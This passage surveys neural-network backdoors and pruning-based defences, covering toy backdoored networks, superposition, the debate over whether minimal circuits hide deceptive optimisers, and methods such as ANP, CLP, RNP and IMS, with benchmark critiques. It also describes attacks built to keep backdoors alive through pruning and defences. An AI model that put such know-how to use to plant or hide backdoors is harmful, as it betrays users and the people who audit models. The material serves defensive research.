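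Zhang's circuits did contain much of what the model uses to predict each class. The test used a model with 70% of its weights removed and no retraining. Restoring weights inside the unpruned model's circuit for a class undid 93% of the damage to the probabilities of the correct classes, while restoring the same number of weights elsewhere undid at most 42%.

But a search can also assemble a circuit that the model doesn't use. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, mostly reproduced Gao and colleagues' smaller circuits and then tried a nonsense task. The correct next word was "is" after a sentence about someone with a male name and "when" after one about someone with a female name. The model had no reason to learn this, but a circuit of about 30 nodes got more than 95% of the answers right. The real task of choosing "he" or "she" took about 10 nodes.

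In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to refer to the first of two people in a sentence. Drori pruned using only examples where the two people had opposite genders, so the answer could also be worked out from the second name. The full model got 81% of same-gender sentences right, but many of the 77 pruning runs that met the loss target produced circuits that relied on the second name and failed on almost every same-gender sentence.

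Drori set removed nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits, but thinks that setting them to their average values might have given more faithful ones. A smaller circuit wasn't necessarily a better account of the model in these experiments. The pruned network could also behave differently from the original on inputs that weren't in the pruning data.

### One neuron with a backdoor

Suppose a search does reach the fewest neurons possible. That network can still contain a backdoor, as a small change to the toy network shows. Change its first neuron to

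h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 + 2t − 1)

and leave the other three as they were. On clean inputs t is 0, so h1 and h2 still agree. A defender who prunes down to one neuron can keep either of them, and nothing in the clean data favours h2. Keeping h2 removes the backdoor. Keeping h1 leaves a network with one hidden neuron, the fewest possible, that answers 1 whenever t = 1.

The table shows what happens with other weights on t when h1 is the only neuron left. Its output weight is still 0.5, and the threshold is still 0.4.

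| Weight on t | Clean accuracy | Answer for x1 = x2 = 0, t = 1 | Answer when one of x1 and x2 is 1, t = 1 | Answer for x1 = x2 = 1, t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the network with a weight of 0 is right on every triggered input. With a weight of 2, the trigger always produces the answer 1, and with a weight of −1 it always produces 0, which is a different backdoor. Clean accuracy is the same in all four cases because the network multiplies this weight by t, which is 0 on clean inputs. Fine-tuning on clean data doesn't correct the weight, just as it didn't change the weights of h3.

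Real inputs seldom have a separate component that is always zero, but clean data can leave parts of the input almost unused. Handwritten digits, for example, rarely extend into the corner where Gu and colleagues placed their bright mark.

The example also depends on counting neurons. If the defender counts weights instead, the weight on t is unnecessary. Wanda would give it a score of 2 × 0 = 0 and remove it before the weights on x1 and x2.

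Some triggers, however, don't need a weight of their own because they work by making an ordinary input unusually large. Suppose x1 can also take the value 2. The clean neuron ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) then outputs 1 when x1 = 2 and x2 = 0, and the network wrongly answers 1. Such a trigger can work even in a network with no unnecessary weights. Here, removing either of the neuron's two weights or its bias would break the task.

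### Superposition

Superposition may also lead real networks to share neurons between the task and a backdoor. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network can represent more features than it has neurons by using a combination of activations for each feature instead of a separate neuron. Gao and colleagues mention this as a possible reason why neurons in ordinary language models activate in patterns that don't match any concept people recognise.

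Suppose neuron a outputs 1 for images with wheels and neuron b outputs 1 for images with fur. In the next layer, ReLU(a + b − 1) is zero if only one of them is active and 1 if both are. A backdoor trigger that activates both neurons can use this combination, so it doesn't need its own neuron in the earlier layer. A layer of 512 neurons has 130,816 pairs of neurons. Removing a or b would disable the trigger, but the network would also lose its wheel or fur detector.

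An image of a dog in a car would produce the same response by mistake. Sharing neurons this way works well only if the features rarely occur together, and an attacker can choose a trigger that almost never occurs in ordinary images.

Liu and colleagues had to deliberately train their backdoors to share neurons with the main task, but under superposition, this sharing could happen without any effort by the attacker. Asking for a smaller network might even make sharing more likely, since the attacker would have fewer neurons to train.

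Researchers disagree about how much real networks mix features. The abstract of *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* cites earlier work in which components did different things on different kinds of input. In Zhang's unpruned image transformer, 2.66% of the nodes appeared in at least 90% of the class circuits, about 14 times the share expected by chance. These nodes may do general processing that every class needs, so this is evidence that classes share nodes, but not specifically evidence of superposition.

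Arora, Wu and colleagues, however, report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computation can be described with as few neurons as features from sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks trained to separate mixed signals. If that holds widely, neurons in ordinary language models mix signals less than the hypothesis suggests, and removing individual neurons should be more selective.

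### Are minimal circuits free of hidden optimisers?

AI safety researchers have debated a more general version of the question. In 2018, Paul Christiano asked whether the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem can contain a hidden optimiser. A Boolean circuit is a set of logic gates connected without loops, so "circuit" here means the whole program, not part of a neural network. In this debate, a hidden optimiser is a process that solves the problem only because doing so serves its own goals, so it might stop in other circumstances.

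Christiano suspected that the smallest circuit would not contain such optimisers. A hidden optimiser has to work out whether it should solve the problem well, and on the problem's own inputs the answer is always yes. A circuit with that answer built in could leave out this reasoning, so it would be smaller and perform just as well. The hope that pruning removes backdoors rests on a similar idea, that behaviour the task doesn't need uses extra neurons.

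Christiano presented this as an intuition, not a proof. He noted that terms such as "optimiser" lacked a clear definition. Even if a smaller circuit exists, the hidden reasoning could also be so entangled with the useful computation that no efficient procedure could separate them and find that circuit.

In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, a 2019 post, Evan Hubinger argued that the smallest circuit can behave deceptively after all. The argument has four steps:

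1. Take a large set of tasks, such as classifying an image according to given training data. Assume that the smallest circuit that does well on all of them contains a learning procedure, which searches for a good model for each task and then runs it.
2. Assume that on at least one task, the search finds a model that behaves deceptively.
3. Combine the tasks into one large task that starts by picking one of them at random. Doing well on the large task is the same as doing well on the separate tasks on average, so the smallest circuit is also the same.
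4. The smallest circuit for the large task therefore behaves deceptively on some of its inputs.

The argument works because a small search procedure doesn't have to find small models. Hubinger left open how to make the inner search favour minimal circuits too, a problem he called "forwarding the guarantee".

One commenter doubted the first assumption, arguing that a circuit with the search's results built in would skip the search and so need less computation. Hubinger replied that a table of results grows with the number of tasks, while a learning procedure doesn't, so the procedure is smaller once there are enough tasks. The commenter accepted that a table would be too large but still expected good built-in rules to beat a search.

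Another commenter pointed out that the proof never uses the meaning of "deceptive", so it works for any property of a circuit's behaviour. It doesn't use the assumption about search either. It shows that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks has the property on one of them, then the smallest circuit for some single task has it too. The converse is trivial, since a set can contain just one task. The proof therefore shows that two open questions are equivalent but doesn't settle either. Hubinger agreed that the proof could be generalised, but said that the account of search makes its assumptions plausible.

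The proof also covers backdoors, because giving the attacker's answer when the trigger is present is a property of a circuit's behaviour. But the proof assumes there is a task whose smallest circuit already has this property. A defender wants to know whether such a task exists, so the proof gives no reason to expect backdoors in minimal networks.

Christiano's intuition applies to backdoors that add to the size being minimized. The toy task needs one logic gate, x1 AND x2. With the backdoor, it becomes (x1 AND x2) OR t, which needs two. The smallest circuit of two-input gates that does the clean task therefore has no backdoor. The smallest network counted in neurons may still have one, because a neuron can read any number of inputs without adding to the neuron count.

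But counting gates doesn't always help. Suppose an extra input s equals the correct answer on every clean example. The smallest circuit then has no gates and outputs s, so anyone who controls s controls the answer. The circuits in Drori's experiment that relied on the second name had a similar fault, because the examples used for pruning never distinguished the shortcut from the real task.

### When a smaller network has to be clean

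Let m be the fewest neurons of a given network that can do the task, and B the fewest that can do the task and also carry the backdoor. If pruning leaves a network that does the task with fewer than B neurons, its small size proves that the backdoor is gone. Such a network exists only if B is larger than m.

In the original toy network, m is 1 and B is 2, because the backdoor needs h3 in addition to h1 or h2. The backdoor could therefore survive pruning by output weight down to two neurons, but not down to one. With the changed h1, m and B are both 1, so no amount of pruning that preserves the task can guarantee that the backdoor is gone.

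The inference therefore requires the following:

- **The backdoor must cost extra neurons.** If the fewest neurons that do the task can also carry the backdoor, size gives no information about it.
- **Pruning must get below B.** It isn't enough to reach a set from which no single neuron can be dropped, because that set may still be large enough to include the backdoor.
- **The remaining weights must stay fixed.** Fine-tuning can make fewer neurons do more, so B no longer applies. In the experiments by Iwahana and colleagues, fine-tuning on clean data restored some backdoors that pruning had interrupted.

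The defender also needs validation data that represent the task well, but even with perfect data, they can't calculate B without knowing the trigger. Both versions of the toy network can end up with one neuron and 100% clean accuracy, so the defender can't tell from these two figures whether the backdoor is gone. An attacker can even design a backdoor that stays inactive until someone compresses the network.

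## Pruning criteria made to find backdoor neurons

Neuron count and clean accuracy can't show whether a backdoor is gone. Several pruning defences from 2021 onwards therefore look for neurons whose behaviour would let a trigger work, whether or not the task also uses them, and leave most idle neurons in place.

For a trigger to flip the answer, some neurons must react strongly to it. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, measured this reaction directly:

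trigger-activated change = average size of (neuron's output with the trigger − its output without)

In the original toy network, the trigger-activated change is 1 for h3 and 0 for the other three neurons. In the altered version, where h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 + 2t − 1), it is 1.75 for h1 and 0 for its clean twin h2. A defender who doesn't have the trigger can't calculate this change and needs a substitute measure. Iwahana and colleagues write that the substitutes in existing methods often agree poorly with the trigger-activated change.

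### Adversarial Neuron Pruning

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, disturbed the neurons instead of the inputs. They multiplied each neuron's incoming weights by 1 + δ and its bias by 1 + ξ, so that a ReLU neuron outputs

ReLU((1 + δ) × weighted inputs + (1 + ξ) × bias)

Neither δ nor ξ may exceed ε in size. Within that limit, the method searches for the values that most increase the loss on clean images.

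They did this to three ResNet-18 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, two of which had backdoors. With the same budget, the backdoored networks made more errors than the clean one. In most of their errors, they predicted the attacker's target class, although no image contained the trigger.

Wu and Wang's explanation is that a backdoor neuron outputs almost nothing on clean images until the disturbance activates it. Suppose a neuron's weighted inputs add up to 1 and its bias is −2, so it outputs zero. With ε = 0.4, the disturbance can multiply the weights by 1.4 and the bias by 0.6. The sum is then 1.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 2 = 0.2, and the neuron fires.

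Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) uses this to learn a mask, with a multiplier m between 0 and 1 for each neuron. It minimises

α × (clean loss with the mask) + (1 − α) × (clean loss with the mask under the worst disturbance)

where α sets the balance between accuracy and resistance to the disturbance. The steps are:

1. Set every m to 1.
2. Take a batch of clean images and estimate the worst disturbance with one gradient step.
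3. Adjust the mask to lower the combined loss, keeping each m between 0 and 1.
4. After 2,000 rounds of steps 2 and 3, remove the neurons whose m is below 0.2 and return the others to full strength.

The method removes a neuron by setting its incoming weights to zero but keeping its bias. It does no fine-tuning. Batch normalisation would cancel some of the disturbance, so in networks that use it, the method disturbs the normalisation's scale and shift instead.

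With 500 clean images, 1% of the training set, ANP lowered average attack success across six attacks from 97.6% to 1.2%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.0% to 92.5%. Fine-pruning left attack success at 21.3%. Fine-tuning in large steps lowered it to 3.0%, but clean accuracy dropped to 87.0%.

These results depend on the settings. The table shows four runs against the Blend attack, which mixes a faint random pattern into the whole image.

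| Budget ε | Gradient steps per disturbance | Neurons removed | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 159 | 65.2% | 93.6% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 259 | 0.9% | 92.7% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 233 | 0.5% | 93.4% |
| 0.4 | 10 | 296 | 31.3% | 94.3% |

The last run removed the most neurons, yet the attack still worked almost a third of the time. It also had the highest clean accuracy, so a defender choosing among these four runs on that basis would have picked it. Wu and Wang think too strong a disturbance makes many harmless neurons look suspicious. They suggest tuning the settings on a known attack, since the same settings worked across attacks in their tests.

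ANP assumes that perturbing the weights can activate a backdoor neuron on clean images. This assumption fails for h3 = ReLU(t) in the toy network, because t is 0 on clean inputs and h3 stays at 0 whatever its weight is multiplied by. Lowering h3's mask therefore doesn't reduce the loss, so ANP doesn't prune h3.

### Channel Lipschitzness Pruning

Zheng and colleagues' substitute for trigger-activated change needs no data. It uses the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can magnify a change in its input. If a neuron's constant is 5, changing an image by a distance of 0.1 changes the neuron's output by at most 0.5. A neuron that reacts strongly to a small trigger should have a high constant.

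The exact constant is hard to calculate, so the method uses an upper bound:

bound = (magnification by the neuron's own weights) × (product of the largest magnifications of all earlier layers)

ReLU never magnifies a difference, so it adds nothing to the bound. All neurons in a layer share the second factor, which means that comparing them requires only the first. For a convolutional channel, the first factor is the spectral norm of its weights, the most that they can stretch any input when arranged as a matrix. The method, Channel Lipschitzness Pruning (CLP), then has four steps:

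1. Merge each batch normalisation with the convolution before it.
2. Calculate the spectral norm of every channel.
3. Find the mean μ and standard deviation s of these norms in each layer.
4. Remove every channel whose norm exceeds μ + u × s.

The only setting is u, which Zheng and colleagues set to 3 for CIFAR-10 and 5 for Tiny ImageNet. In a layer with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, these values would give cut-offs of 1.6 and 2.0, so the method would prune a channel with a norm of 1.8 at u = 3 but keep it at u = 5.

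On ResNet-18, CLP took 2.87 seconds without a graphics card. The table shows Zheng and colleagues' averages over seven attacks on each dataset.

| Dataset | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.7% | 2.8% | 94.0% | 93.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 97.5% | 1.9% | 63.4% | 62.4% |

The paper's comparison with other defences is less reliable. For three of the seven attacks on CIFAR-10, it reports the same accuracy and attack success, to two decimal places, for ANP and a fine-tuning method called NAD, which looks like a copying error.

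Magnitude pruning keeps the neurons with large weights, whereas CLP prunes them because it assumes that backdoor neurons have unusually large weights for their layer. In the altered toy network, the incoming weights of h1 have a norm of about 2.45 and those of h2 a norm of 1.41. CLP would therefore correctly prune h1 before h2, although the two are identical on clean inputs. In the original toy network, however, h3 has a norm of only 1, which is lower than the norms of both task neurons.

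Like magnitude scores, CLP's norms depend on the scale of the weights, so an attacker who sets weights by hand can rescale a backdoor neuron until it no longer stands out in its layer.

One value among n can lie at most √(n − 1) standard deviations from the mean, so with a cut-off of u = 3, the method can't prune any neurons from a layer of ten or fewer. Zheng and colleagues found that the best value of u was about 9 for VGG-16, while values of 3 to 4 generally worked for the other architectures they tested. A defender with no data can't check which value suits a given network.

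### Reconstructive Neuron Pruning

Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, made the network forget its task and watched what happened as it recovered. Their method, RNP, works as follows:

1. **Unlearn.** Change all the weights to raise the loss on clean images, and stop when accuracy reaches the level of guessing.
2. **Relearn through a mask.** Freeze the changed weights and give each neuron a multiplier m, which starts at 1 and can only take values from 0 to 1. Adjust the multipliers to lower the loss on the same images.
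3. **Prune.** Go back to the original network and remove the neurons whose m ended below a threshold.

Step 1, unlearning, maximises loss(θ) over the weights θ and can change every weight separately, which gives new weights θ′. Step 2, relearning, minimises loss(m × θ′) over m, which can only scale down whole neurons.

The clean images contain no trigger, so unlearning mostly damages the features that the task uses and leaves the backdoor largely intact. The unlearned network tends to predict the attacker's target class for every clean image, so the defender can also identify the target. Li, Lyu and colleagues think that relearning repurposes the backdoor neurons to make up for lost features, and that this lowers the neurons' multipliers. The multipliers may instead fall simply because, when the network predicts the target class for every clean image, turning down the neurons that favour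 that class lowers the loss.

Unlearning and relearning are both necessary. Against BadNets on CIFAR-10, relearning without unlearning left attack success at 100%. Pruning straight after unlearning removed the backdoor but reduced clean accuracy to 40.5%.

Li, Lyu and colleagues tested 12 attacks on ResNet-18 with 500 clean images. The table shows attack success for five of them and the average for all 12, with the number of neurons removed.

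| Attack | No defence | Fine-pruning | ANP | RNP | Removed by ANP | Removed by RNP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 15.1% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 94 | 41 |
| Blend | 100% | 68.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 42 | 28 |
| Dynamic | 100% | 41.7% | 9.2% | 15.2% | 69 | 59 |
| FC | 100% | 98.5% | 74.8% | 1.8% | 199 | 155 |
| LIRA | 100% | 87.8% | 20.3% | 13.5% | 158 | 112 |
| Average of 12 | 96.3% | 56.5% | 14.3% | 5.0% | 110 | 76 |

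Average clean accuracy was 93.5% without a defence, 90.6% after ANP and 92.2% after RNP. ANP did worst against FC, an attack that makes the backdoor's features collide with those of ordinary images. Li, Lyu and colleagues suspect that disturbing neurons can't separate the two in that case.

Papers that test the same competing method can get very different results. After pruning with ANP, a version of BadNets that shifts every class to the next one still succeeded 86.2% of the time in Zheng and colleagues' test, but 6.2% of the time in this paper's. Both used ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 and 500 clean images.

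The pruning threshold matters for RNP as well. These are the results for one BadNets network:

| Threshold for m | Neurons removed | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 100% | 93.4% |
| 0.6 | 11 | 95.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.65 | 23 | 81% | 92.8% |
| 0.7 | 41 | 0.2% | 92.2% |
| 0.75 | 75 | 0% | 91.2% |
| 0.8 | 178 | 0% | 86.9% |

As the number of pruned neurons rises from 23 to 41, the backdoor almost disappears, while clean accuracy changes by only 0.6 points. The defender can't see when this happens. Li, Lyu and colleagues prune until clean accuracy has dropped by about two points, which was enough in this case.

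RNP assumes that unlearning leaves the backdoor neurons distinct from the task's neurons. This assumption holds less well when the attacker poisons fewer images. With 5,000 poisoned images out of 50,000, RNP kept 92.2% clean accuracy. With 500, it kept 84.8% and left attack success at 5.3%. With 250, it removed the backdoor but kept only 56.3% clean accuracy. ANP did worse with both 500 and 250 poisoned images. RNP also lost about 8 to 12 points of accuracy on EfficientNet-B0, possibly because this small network had too few neurons for it to work with.

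More clean data can make RNP worse. When Li, Lyu and colleagues increased the clean set from 500 images to 5,000, clean accuracy after pruning fell from nearly 90% to below 30% for two attacks that cover the whole image with a complex pattern. The researchers suspect that longer exposure to clean data made the method prune task neurons by accident.

They also built two attacks to hide backdoor neurons. In one, they disturbed the neurons that RNP had identified and then fine-tuned the network on clean images. The attack worked 73% of the time before any defence, 54% after ANP and 18% after RNP.

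### Invertible pruning masks

ANP and RNP test only whether the network works without the suspected neurons. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2025) added a test of whether the backdoor still works after removing the task's neurons and keeping the suspected ones.

The simplest way to do this would be to divide all neurons into two groups. Each group would then have to work as a network on its own, with some neurons left in every layer, and the backdoor group could not be small. Dunnett and colleagues therefore let most neurons belong to both. Each neuron has two learned numbers between 0 and 1: a says which side it belongs to, and s says how far both sides share it. With σ as the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and k as a constant that sharpens the choice, the two masks are

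mask = σ(k(a − 0.5)) + s × σ(k(0.5 − a))

inverse mask = σ(k(0.5 − a)) + s × σ(k(a − 0.5))

When k is large, the extreme cases are simple:

| a | s | Mask | Inverse mask | Role of the neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Task only |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Backdoor only |
| 0 or 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Shared |

The method, called IMS, compares the class probabilities that two versions of the network give. It multiplies the two probabilities for each class and adds up the products. The total is close to 1 if both versions are confident of the same class and close to 0 if they are confident of different ones. The losses are

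agreement loss = −log(total)

disagreement loss = −log(1 − total)

Training then has three parts:

1. **Starting masks.** On clean images, choose a and s so that the masked network agrees with the original and the inverse-masked network disagrees with it. A penalty on s keeps the number of shared neurons down.
2. **Inner problem.** For each clean image, find a change that makes the original network switch its answer. The inverse-masked network must give the same new answer, which steers the search towards changes that work through backdoor neurons.
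3. **Outer problem.** Adjust a and s so that the masked network gives the original answer on the changed images, while still meeting the goals of the first two parts.

The changed images stand in for the triggered images the defender doesn't have, which gives IMS an advantage over methods that feed the network only clean images. In the altered toy network, a search over inputs can raise t, which shows that h1 responds and h2 doesn't.

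Dunnett and colleagues report that IMS outperforms existing pruning defences, still works with little clean data and is competitive with the best fine-tuning methods. They emphasise that it can restore the correct answer on triggered images. This is a stricter test than attack success, because a network that labels a triggered stop sign "yield" may no longer give the attacker's chosen label but is still wrong. They also report preliminary results on vision transformers, for which they knew of no earlier pruning defence.

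IMS assumes that the changes found in the inner problem work through the same neurons as the real trigger. Networks without backdoors also make mistakes on carefully altered images, so the search may find an ordinary weakness instead. IMS also assumes that at least some backdoor neurons aren't shared. Both masks keep every shared neuron, so IMS couldn't remove a backdoor that runs entirely through them, as the backdoors in Liu and colleagues' networks do.

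### Other signals

*Pre-Activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons* (2022), also from Zheng's group, showed that a backdoor neuron's total before the activation function has a clearly different distribution on clean and triggered images. One of the paper's scores for finding these neurons is the divergence between a neuron's distribution on clean samples and a hypothetical distribution based on poisoned statistics.

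Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, used the mismatch between a neuron's weights and its contribution to the task. They measured how much the clean loss and the backdoor loss rose when they removed each neuron. Most backdoor neurons had larger weights than task neurons that mattered equally to the clean loss, presumably because the extra weight served the backdoor. Part of their method therefore learns a mask that minimises

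clean loss + λ × (sum of each neuron's weight norm × its mask value)

so large neurons that do little for the task lose the most. This removed simple backdoors but not those from advanced attacks such as DFST and LIRA, whose backdoor neurons may have small weights. That possibility also counts against CLP. Li, Jiang and Yi added an unlearning step similar to RNP's, which shrinks the task neurons and exposes small backdoor neurons.

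*CL-Guard* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the task instead. It measures how much each neuron contributes to the network's answers on clean images and builds a critical set of 60% of the neurons. About half of this set is the top contributors. The method draws the rest at random from the middle group, repeating the draw to find the set that best preserves accuracy. It then trains the network with the other 40% masked. In a second stage, it uses two versions of the network to train each other. CL-Guard averaged about 95.4% on the paper's own index of security effectiveness, which the paper reports as a 21.2% improvement over the fine-tuning method FT-SAM.

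The table compares what each method treats as a sign of a backdoor.

| Method | Sign of a backdoor neuron | Clean data needed |
|---|---|---|
| ANP | Disturbing its weights causes errors on clean images | Yes |
| CLP | Its weights can magnify input changes unusually strongly | No |
| RNP | Relearning turns it down after the network unlearns the task | Yes |
| IMS | It carries artificial triggers when the task's neurons are gone | Yes |
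| Pre-activation statistics | Its totals on clean images differ from those on poisoned data | Yes, for the divergence score |
| Magnitude deviation | Its weights are too large for its contribution to the task | Yes |
| CL-Guard | It contributes little to answers on clean images | Yes |

CL-Guard is the closest of these to the original theory of spare capacity, but Xiao and colleagues recognise that backdoor neurons can also rank high for the target class. They compare rankings across classes to keep such neurons out of the critical set.

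### How much capacity the backdoors used

ResNet-18 has 4,810 neurons by Wu and Wang's count. RNP removed 28 to 155 of them (0.6% to 3.2%). Liu and colleagues had to prune most of a layer because their ranking removed the idle neurons first. In a small digit classifier, Wu and Wang reduced attack success to 0.4% by removing only two neurons from the second layer, with clean accuracy at 99.0%. Removing 150 neurons from a later layer of the same network left attack success at 4.4% and lowered clean accuracy more.

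These figures support one part of the spare-capacity theory, that a network can carry a backdoor with little loss of performance on its task. They also show that a defender can remove a backdoor while leaving almost all the spare capacity in place. But breaking a backdoor may require pruning fewer neurons than the backdoor uses.

If a few dozen extra neurons can carry a backdoor, size alone cannot rule one out unless pruning gets within a few dozen neurons of the smallest network for the task.

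The evidence is weaker for the other part of the theory, that backdoor neurons are dormant on clean data. Wu and Wang assumed this when they explained why ANP works. *UNIT* (2024) compared the activations of backdoor neurons on 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered images and found much higher values on the triggered ones, but a neuron can be more active on triggered images and still be active on clean ones. Li, Jiang and Yi found neurons whose removal raised both the clean loss and the backdoor loss, so at least some backdoor neurons also contribute to the clean task.

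In the masks that ANP and RNP learn, every multiplier starts at 1 and changes only if the change would affect the loss on clean images. A neuron that stays inactive on those images, even after ANP's disturbance or RNP's unlearning, keeps its multiplier of 1 and remains in the network. RNP, like ANP, would therefore keep the toy network's h3. Any neuron these methods remove must have been active on some clean images or have become active when the method altered the network.

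## How backdoor removal by pruning is measured

Most papers on pruning defences report the attack success rate after the defence and the loss of clean accuracy. Both results depend on choices that differ between papers, such as how to set the pruning threshold and how much clean data to allow. Neither shows whether pruning removed the backdoor or only stopped it from working.

### The standard scorecard

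The defence effectiveness rating combines the two results in one number:

rating = ½ × [max(0, fall in attack success) − max(0, fall in clean accuracy) + 1]

Both falls are fractions, so a fall of 20 percentage points counts as 0.2. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5, and one that completely removes a backdoor that always worked, without reducing accuracy, scores 1.

In the tests by Li, Lyu and colleagues, RNP lowered average attack success from 96.3% to 5.0% and clean accuracy from 93.5% to 92.2%. Its rating is

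½ × [0.913 − 0.013 + 1] = 0.95

ANP left attack success at 14.3% and clean accuracy at 90.6%, which gives 0.90.

The rating gives equal weight to a percentage point of attack success and a percentage point of clean accuracy. If a backdoor works every time, a defence that halves its success rate without lowering clean accuracy scores 0.75, and so does one that removes the backdoor but lowers clean accuracy by 50 points.

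A defence can get a rating above 0.5 even if it makes the network useless. If a ten-class classifier ends up assigning every image to one class other than the attacker's target, attack success is zero. Its clean accuracy might fall from 94% to 10%, and the rating would still be 0.58.

Xu and colleagues count a backdoor as removed only if attack success is 5% or less and clean accuracy is within 20 percentage points of where it started. They added the second condition after an early version of their ANP code produced networks that met the first but had only 10% clean accuracy. In their later tests, the second condition also disqualified 48 runs of RNP.

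### Pruning and fine-tuning on BackdoorBench

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) write in *BackdoorBench* that papers often test a new method against only a few earlier ones, on a few models and datasets. Their benchmark runs 20 attacks and 32 defences in one code base. They evaluated 11,492 pairs of attack and defence across five poisoning rates, four architectures and four datasets.

Wu and colleagues divide the methods for repairing a trained network into those that change its structure and those that adjust its weights. Fine-pruning, ANP and CLP belong to the first group, although fine-pruning also adjusts the weights.

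Xu and colleagues used the benchmark's code to repeat several of these comparisons on CIFAR-10. Against BadNets, plain fine-tuning, fine-pruning and ANP each removed the backdoor in all 11 runs. Fine-tuning lowered clean accuracy by 1.0 points and ANP lowered it by 6.5, while fine-pruning raised it by 0.2.

Fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD, another fine-tuning method, removed the backdoor in only one of 69 combined runs against Blend and three other attacks. ANP removed it in 21 of 23. Fine-pruning did no better than the methods that remove no neurons, so which neurons a defence prunes seems to matter more than whether it prunes at all.

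The training settings used to plant a backdoor also affect the result. Xu and colleagues tested a version of fine-pruning that, like the original, prunes only the last convolutional layer. On networks trained with their own settings, this method did not remove a BadNets backdoor in any of 88 runs, at pruning ratios from 10% to 95%. When they planted the same kind of backdoor with BackdoorBench's settings, the method reduced attack success to 2%. Pruning 30% of the channels throughout the network worked with both sets of settings.

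They couldn't identify the cause. Changing only the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, did not make last-layer pruning work. A defender who receives a finished network usually doesn't know how the attacker trained it, so a pruning method that succeeds on a benchmark may not work on that network.

### Thresholds chosen by attack success

ANP gives every neuron a mask value and removes the neurons whose values fall below a threshold. BackdoorBench's version tries a range of thresholds and, among those that keep clean accuracy within 10% of its original value, picks the one with the lowest attack success on the test set. A real defender without the trigger can't choose a threshold this way because measuring attack success requires the trigger.

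Xu and colleagues reanalysed saved results under a rule that a defender could follow. Under this rule, the defender chooses the threshold that prunes the most within the same accuracy limit. The table shows how much ANP reduced the accuracy of networks that had never had a backdoor.

| Attack whose training settings the network shared | Threshold chosen by attack success | Threshold chosen by clean accuracy alone |
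|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 2.49 points | 6.44 points |
| WaNet | 1.78 points | 6.79 points |

The increase for BadNets was 3.95 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.35 to 5.55. Xu and colleagues had predicted that the two rules would agree to within a point.

On backdoored networks, the two rules chose the same threshold in 97 of 110 runs, and ANP removed the BadNets backdoor in every run under both. On networks without a backdoor, they agreed in only 35 of 110 runs. Attack success on these networks is close to zero at every threshold, so the benchmark's rule chooses a threshold based on random variation and often prunes very little. This makes ANP look nearly harmless on clean networks, although a defender who can't measure attack success would prune them much more heavily.

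The accuracy limit is hard to choose. A limit of 10% allows a network with 93.7% accuracy to lose more than nine points. In their own set-up, Xu and colleagues let ANP lose only two points. It removed the backdoor in three of 14 runs, and average attack success afterwards was 51%. Pruning a fixed 20% of neurons instead removed the backdoor in five of eight runs, but it lowered accuracy by 7.7 points on average and destroyed two of the networks.

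In the earlier tests of ANP and RNP, small changes in settings also determined whether backdoors survived. A fair test therefore has to set the threshold rule in advance and use only information a defender would have.

### A never-poisoned twin

Researchers usually measure a defence's side effects by how much accuracy a backdoored network loses. This loss alone isn't enough to separate the effect of dealing with the backdoor from the harm that the defence would do to any network.

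Xu and colleagues separate the two with a control network called a never-poisoned twin. They train it with the same settings and random seed as the backdoored network, but with the original images in place of the poisoned ones. They then apply the same defence to both networks. The twin's loss of accuracy is the "tare", named after the container weight that a scale subtracts.

BackdoorBench doesn't accept a poisoning rate of zero, so most of these twins were trained with ten poisoned images out of 50,000. Xu and colleagues use a twin only if its attack success rate is below 5%. Twins trained with no poisoned images gave similar results in a smaller test.

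The table shows how much accuracy BadNets networks and their twins lost, averaged over 11 runs. It uses BackdoorBench's threshold rule for ANP. SAU and I-BAU are more elaborate fine-tuning methods.

| Defence | Loss in the backdoored network | Loss in the twin |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 points | 0.13 points |
| NAD | 2.10 points | 0.33 points |
| Fine-pruning | −0.22 points | 1.05 points |
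| ANP | 6.50 points | 2.49 points |
| SAU | 1.39 points | 2.70 points |
| I-BAU | 3.85 points | 5.70 points |

Fine-pruning lowered the twins' accuracy by about a point, from about 93.7% to 92.7%. The backdoored networks rose from about 91.6% to 91.9%, regaining a little of the accuracy they had lost to poisoning, so the first column alone doesn't show that fine-pruning can reduce accuracy.

A lower starting accuracy can by itself change how much accuracy a network loses, so subtracting the second column from the first doesn't give the accuracy lost by removing a backdoor. Xu and colleagues checked this on networks without backdoors, lowering the starting accuracy either by mislabelling some training images or by using fewer images. Scaled to the two-point gap in the BadNets experiment, mislabelling would make the loss from a defence look 1.1 points smaller, while using fewer images would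 make it look 0.4 points larger. The researchers therefore publish both columns and don't correct one with the other.

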